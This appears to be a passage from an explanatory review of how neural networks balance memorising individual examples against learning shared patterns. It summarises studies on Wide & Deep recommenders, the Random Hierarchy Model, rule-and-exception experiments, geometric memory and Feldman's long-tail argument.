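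They also use "memorization" in an unusual sense, loosely defined as learning which items or features frequently occur together. A frequent combination is a shared pattern, because it helps predict what new users will do. A network that has fitted random labels has learned no such patterns.

For three weeks, a separate 1% of users saw each model's recommendations. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen app that a user installed above one the user did not install.

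| Model | AUC on stored data | Change in app installations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear part only | 0.726 | (baseline) |
| Deep part only | 0.722 | +2.9% |
| Both | 0.728 | +3.9% |

The combined model did best, partly because the deep part can generalise too much. Most users have no interest in a niche app, but the vectors produce a score for every pair of user and app. The linear part can store exceptions with far fewer parameters. The experiment did not vary the number or width of the hidden layers, so it does not show how either affects memorisation. Later papers nonetheless repeated the claim that one part memorises and the other generalises. For example, *Relaxed N-Pairs Loss for Context-Aware Recommendations of Television Content* (2020) describes the system as having "a wide component for memorization and a deep component for generalization".

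More recent work on recommender systems suggests that memorisation and generalisation can be the same process at different levels of detail. *How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?* (2026) compared models that give every item its own label with models that describe each item by several tokens, which related items can share. The token-based models did better when predicting the next item required generalisation, and the single-label models did better when it required memorisation. But when the token-based models generalised to new sequences of items, they were often relying on memorised sequences of tokens. For example, the training data may contain no customer who bought a particular stove after a particular tent, but the stove's tokens may often follow the tent's in other purchases. These models store shared patterns because of how their designers encoded the items, not because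 of extra layers.

### Learning which patterns mean the same thing

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) makes the best theoretical case that depth favours shared patterns. It uses artificial data with a structure loosely like that of images, where a face consists of eyes and a mouth, which consist of edges. In its Random Hierarchy Model, each class can be written as several different strings of high-level symbols, each of those symbols as several strings of lower-level symbols, and so on down to the input. The strings are chosen at random, except that no two symbols can share one.

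In a small example of a two-level hierarchy, the input is a string of four letters, and the network has to answer "yes" or "no".

| Symbol | Possible spellings |
|---|---|
| yes | XY or ZX |
| no | YZ or ZY |
| X | ab or ca |
| Y | bb or ac |
| Z | ba or cc |

To produce a "yes" string, we might choose XY, then write X as ca and Y as bb to get cabb. The rules allow 16 strings, eight for each answer. A network could store all 16 answers separately or store the ten spellings in the table. The saving grows quickly with the size of the hierarchy. With eight classes, eight symbols per level, eight spellings per symbol and three levels, 192 spellings produce 16.8 million strings of eight letters.

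The network receives only the strings and their answers, so it has to infer X, Y and Z. It can do so by tracking how often each pair of letters occurs with each answer.

| First two letters | "Yes" strings | "No" strings | Hidden symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 2 | 0 | X |
| ca | 2 | 0 | X |
| bb | 0 | 2 | Y |
| ac | 0 | 2 | Y |
| ba | 2 | 2 | Z |
| cc | 2 | 2 | Z |

The pairs ab and ca have the same counts, which suggests they are interchangeable. After training on abbb, a network that treats them alike can answer cabb correctly even if it has never seen that string. It has stored the rule that XY means "yes", which covers four different strings.

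With too little data, chance differences hide these similarities. Suppose a hierarchy has L levels, v symbols per level and m spellings per symbol. Within one class, a pair of letters in a given position can arise in m^L ways, spread over mv possible pairs. For the larger hierarchy above, that is 512 ways over 64 pairs, or eight per pair. If the choices are roughly independent, the true frequencies of different pairs vary by about 1/√8, or 35%.

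In a training set of P strings, a given pair occurs with a given class about P/(nmv) times, which here is P/512. The chance error in the measured frequency is therefore about 1/√(P/512). It falls to 35% when P reaches 4,096. Setting the two quantities equal in general gives

P = n × m^L

In the experiments, deep convolutional networks with L + 1 layers needed close to the number of examples given by the formula, and fully connected networks with more than L layers gave similar results. Cagnetta and colleagues counted a task as learned when the test error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. In the larger hierarchy, 4,096 examples are one in every 4,096 possible strings.

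Fully connected networks with one hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of all possible strings. For a hierarchy with two levels and eight each of classes, symbols and spellings, there are 4,096 strings, while the formula for deep networks gives 512 examples. The researchers measured the shallow networks only on two-level hierarchies, so the much larger gap they expect with more levels is an extrapolation. A lack of units does not explain the difference, because all the networks were wide enough to reach zero training loss, and making them wider did not improve test accuracy.

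They also tested directly whether the deep networks had learned which spellings are interchangeable. They replaced the pairs in a string with other spellings of the same symbols and measured how much each layer's representation changed, relative to the difference between two unrelated strings. A score of 1 means the representation changed as much as it would for an unrelated string, and 0 means it did not change. The scores fell towards 0 at about the same number of examples as test error did. Swapping spellings of the lowest-level symbols made little difference from the second layer onwards, and each further level of the hierarchy needed one more layer.

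When trained on far fewer examples, the same deep networks still fitted their training data, but their representations changed when the spelling changed and they did poorly on new strings. So a deep network can memorise single examples, and adding data can shift it towards shared patterns without changing its depth.

Two further conditions have to hold. First, training has to change the network's representations substantially. In the "lazy" regime, where this does not happen, deep networks lost their advantage over shallow ones. Second, individual parts of the input must carry some information about the answer. Under rules that removed this information, deep convolutional networks did little better than guessing on new strings, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings.

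A single hidden layer is enough to learn one level of the hierarchy. When Cagnetta and colleagues gave such a network only the first pair of letters, it needed about n × m^L examples to learn which pairs were interchangeable. Extra layers matter because the network has to repeat this step at each level.

It is less clear how well the model describes real images. For CIFAR-10, with ten classes, three levels and 5 to 15 spellings per symbol, the formula gives 1,250 to 33,750 examples. The researchers consider this comparable to what modern networks need, but they chose plausible values for the number of levels and spellings, and the range is too wide to test the theory strictly. The data also contain no exceptions, so the experiments do not show whether depth changes how many arbitrary answers a network can store.

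### Keeping a rule and its exceptions

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* describes an experiment that measures generalisation and memorisation in the same network. Gabriele Farné, Fabrizio Boncoraglio and Lenka Zdeborová trained convolutional networks on 6,144 CIFAR-10 images. They gave photographs of cats one label and photographs of dogs another, and labelled each of 1,228 photographs of cars with one of the two at random. The networks therefore had to learn to tell cats from dogs and also memorise the label of each car.

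The researchers compared a network with two convolutional layers and one with four, each with about 2.74 million parameters. After training, they froze each network's representation and trained a new linear output layer on it. They varied the penalty on large weights in this layer, from zero upwards, to find the value that gave the fewest errors on new images of cats and dogs.

| Representation | Labels of the cars at the setting with the fewest errors on new images |
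|---|---|
| Two layers, untrained | Forgot a substantial share |
| Two layers, trained | Forgot some |
| Four layers, trained | Remembered all 1,228 |

The four-layer network also made fewer errors on new images than the two-layer one. This improvement did not come from discarding the exceptions, as it would have if depth simply reduced memorisation.

Its representation had only 432 numbers per image. When the earlier layers were left untrained, the output layer could not fit the random labels even without a penalty, so training must have stored information about individual cars in those layers. The two-layer network's representation had 14,204 numbers, and its output layer could fit the labels even before the rest of the network was trained.

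Farné and colleagues caution that the experiment does not show that depth alone caused the improvement. The two-layer network averaged neighbouring pixels before its first layer, which removes detail, and only the four-layer network used batch and layer normalisation. The experiment also used a fixed number of random labels, so it does not show whether the four-layer network was close to its limit or could have stored many more. Depth may therefore shift storage from single examples to shared patterns, or it may improve the network's ability to store both.

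The exceptions may also have been unusually easy to separate from the rule. They were all cars, which look very different from cats and dogs, so a network could store their labels with little effect on the rule. Mislabelled cats and dogs would be a harder test.

The same study's theory shows that a network can do both tasks without much depth. It considers an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values. Such a network amounts to kernel regression, which predicts from similarities to the training examples. In a simple case, the similarity is

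K = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

where ρ is 1 for identical inputs and close to zero for unrelated ones. Suppose μ₁ and μ⋆ are both 1. For a new input with ρ = 0.02, the first term is 0.02 and the second only 0.0004, so the first term determines nearly all of the prediction. For a training example compared with itself, both terms are 1. The second term can therefore store an exception while barely affecting predictions for new inputs.

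In one case, 10% of the labels were random and the rest followed a linear rule. With the right balance between the two terms, the network memorised every random label and made errors on 20.8% of new inputs. The lowest error rate any method could achieve with that much data was 20.1%. A linear model without a hidden layer could do well at memorising the random labels or at predicting labels for new inputs, but not both.

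### Shared structure without many layers

Finite networks with one hidden layer can also learn a rule while memorising a lot of noise. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026), such networks learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The training set contained half of the 12,769 possible sums. In the hardest case, about 5,100 of its answers (80%) were wrong and about 1,300 were right.

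These networks often gave wrong answers to new sums, but their weights still contained the rule. As a number increases from 0 to 112, the weights connecting it to a hidden unit rise and fall roughly like a wave. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each unit's weights. The filtered network answered new sums almost perfectly, while the part they removed mostly reproduced the memorised wrong answers. The filter depends on knowing what form the rule takes, but it could not have supplied the rule, because the answers are right only if the waves learned in training line up correctly.

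They also tried to divide the hidden units into one group for the rule and another for the noise. This improved predictions much less, which suggests that many units contribute to both. A network can therefore store exceptions and shared patterns in the same units, as well as in the same layers.

Facts about the world often have shared structure too. If Anna is Ben's sibling, then Ben is Anna's, so a model can work out one fact from the other. If Carla is Anna's mother and Dan is Carla's parent, then Dan is Anna's grandparent. Basareh and colleagues found that, with at least 360 facts to store, a one-layer transformer needed less width for symmetric or two-step facts like these than for the same number of random ones. The difference appeared only after they tuned the training settings thoroughly. A model therefore does not need many layers to save space by using shared structure.

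Even facts that no pattern predicts can produce useful structure once a model has memorised them. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, using a graph in which many separate paths lead out from one central node. The node names are arbitrary, so a model can learn which nodes are neighbours only by memorising each link. They trained models on all the links and, for 75% of the paths, on the task of naming the first node on the path from the centre to a given endpoint.

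On graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, the models solved this task for paths they had seen only as separate links, in some cases with 100% accuracy. If a model stored the links in a plain lookup table, it would have to step back from the endpoint one node at a time, and learning to chain up to ten such steps should be extremely hard when it is trained only on the final answer.

The models had instead given similar vectors to nodes on the same path. Suppose the nodes on path A all have vectors near (1, 0) and those on path B all have vectors near (0, 1). The dot product of the vectors for A's endpoint and A's first node is then about 1, while the dot product for A's endpoint and B's first node is about 0. A model can therefore match an endpoint to the right first node in one comparison, even though the two never occurred together in training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this geometric memory.

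This geometric arrangement also appeared when the researchers trained models only on the links, without any examples of the path task. On small graphs, the same designs could store the links as a lookup table when the researchers froze the vectors, so lack of space does not explain the arrangement. The table also formed faster, within two training steps compared with about 100 for the geometric arrangement.

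Depth does not seem to explain the arrangement either. It appeared in a simple three-layer network as well as in transformers, and was clearest in a two-layer model, which had no intermediate layers where a lookup table could form. In this comparison, the shallower model stored more of the shared structure. But the models also differed in other ways, and the task is much simpler than ordinary language, so this does not mean that removing layers would help a large language model.

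### When single examples are worth storing

Memorising single examples is sometimes necessary for good predictions. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman argues that datasets often contain many rare kinds of example, and each kind may appear only once in training. If nothing else in the data predicts the label of such an example, a network has to memorise it to recognise the next one of its kind.

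Suppose that 10% of new images belong to rare groups with one training example each. With ten classes, a network that stores none of these examples can only guess, so it gets about 90% of the rare images wrong, which adds nine percentage points to its test error. If a fifth of the examples have wrong labels, a network that stores them might get only 20% of the rare images wrong, which adds two points.

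According to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, a mislabelled example and a correct example of a rare group look statistically the same during training. A network therefore cannot easily memorise only the useful examples, so some of what it memorises will be useless. According to the same review, not every memorised example noticeably affects predictions on test data.

Feldman's proof that memorisation is necessary relies on certain assumptions about the data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how well such results apply to typical datasets, and that memorising labels can make predictions worse when many of them are wrong. But rare examples may be useful beyond their own group. Zhou, Ma and Ge argue in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) that a model can handle new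 combinations of rare features it has memorised.

A network that memorises fewer single examples is not always better. If depth reduced memorisation of common images, the network may have learned shared patterns instead, but less memorisation of rare images might raise test error.

Which examples count as rare also depends on the network's representation. In the small hierarchy of letters, every string is different, so a network that represents the strings as unrelated has to store each one, but a network that recognises X and Y can represent four of them as examples of XY. If extra layers help a network find such symbols, a deeper network would need to store fewer single examples and could still do well on unusual ones. Measuring Feldman's scores at several depths, separately for common and rare images, would test this.
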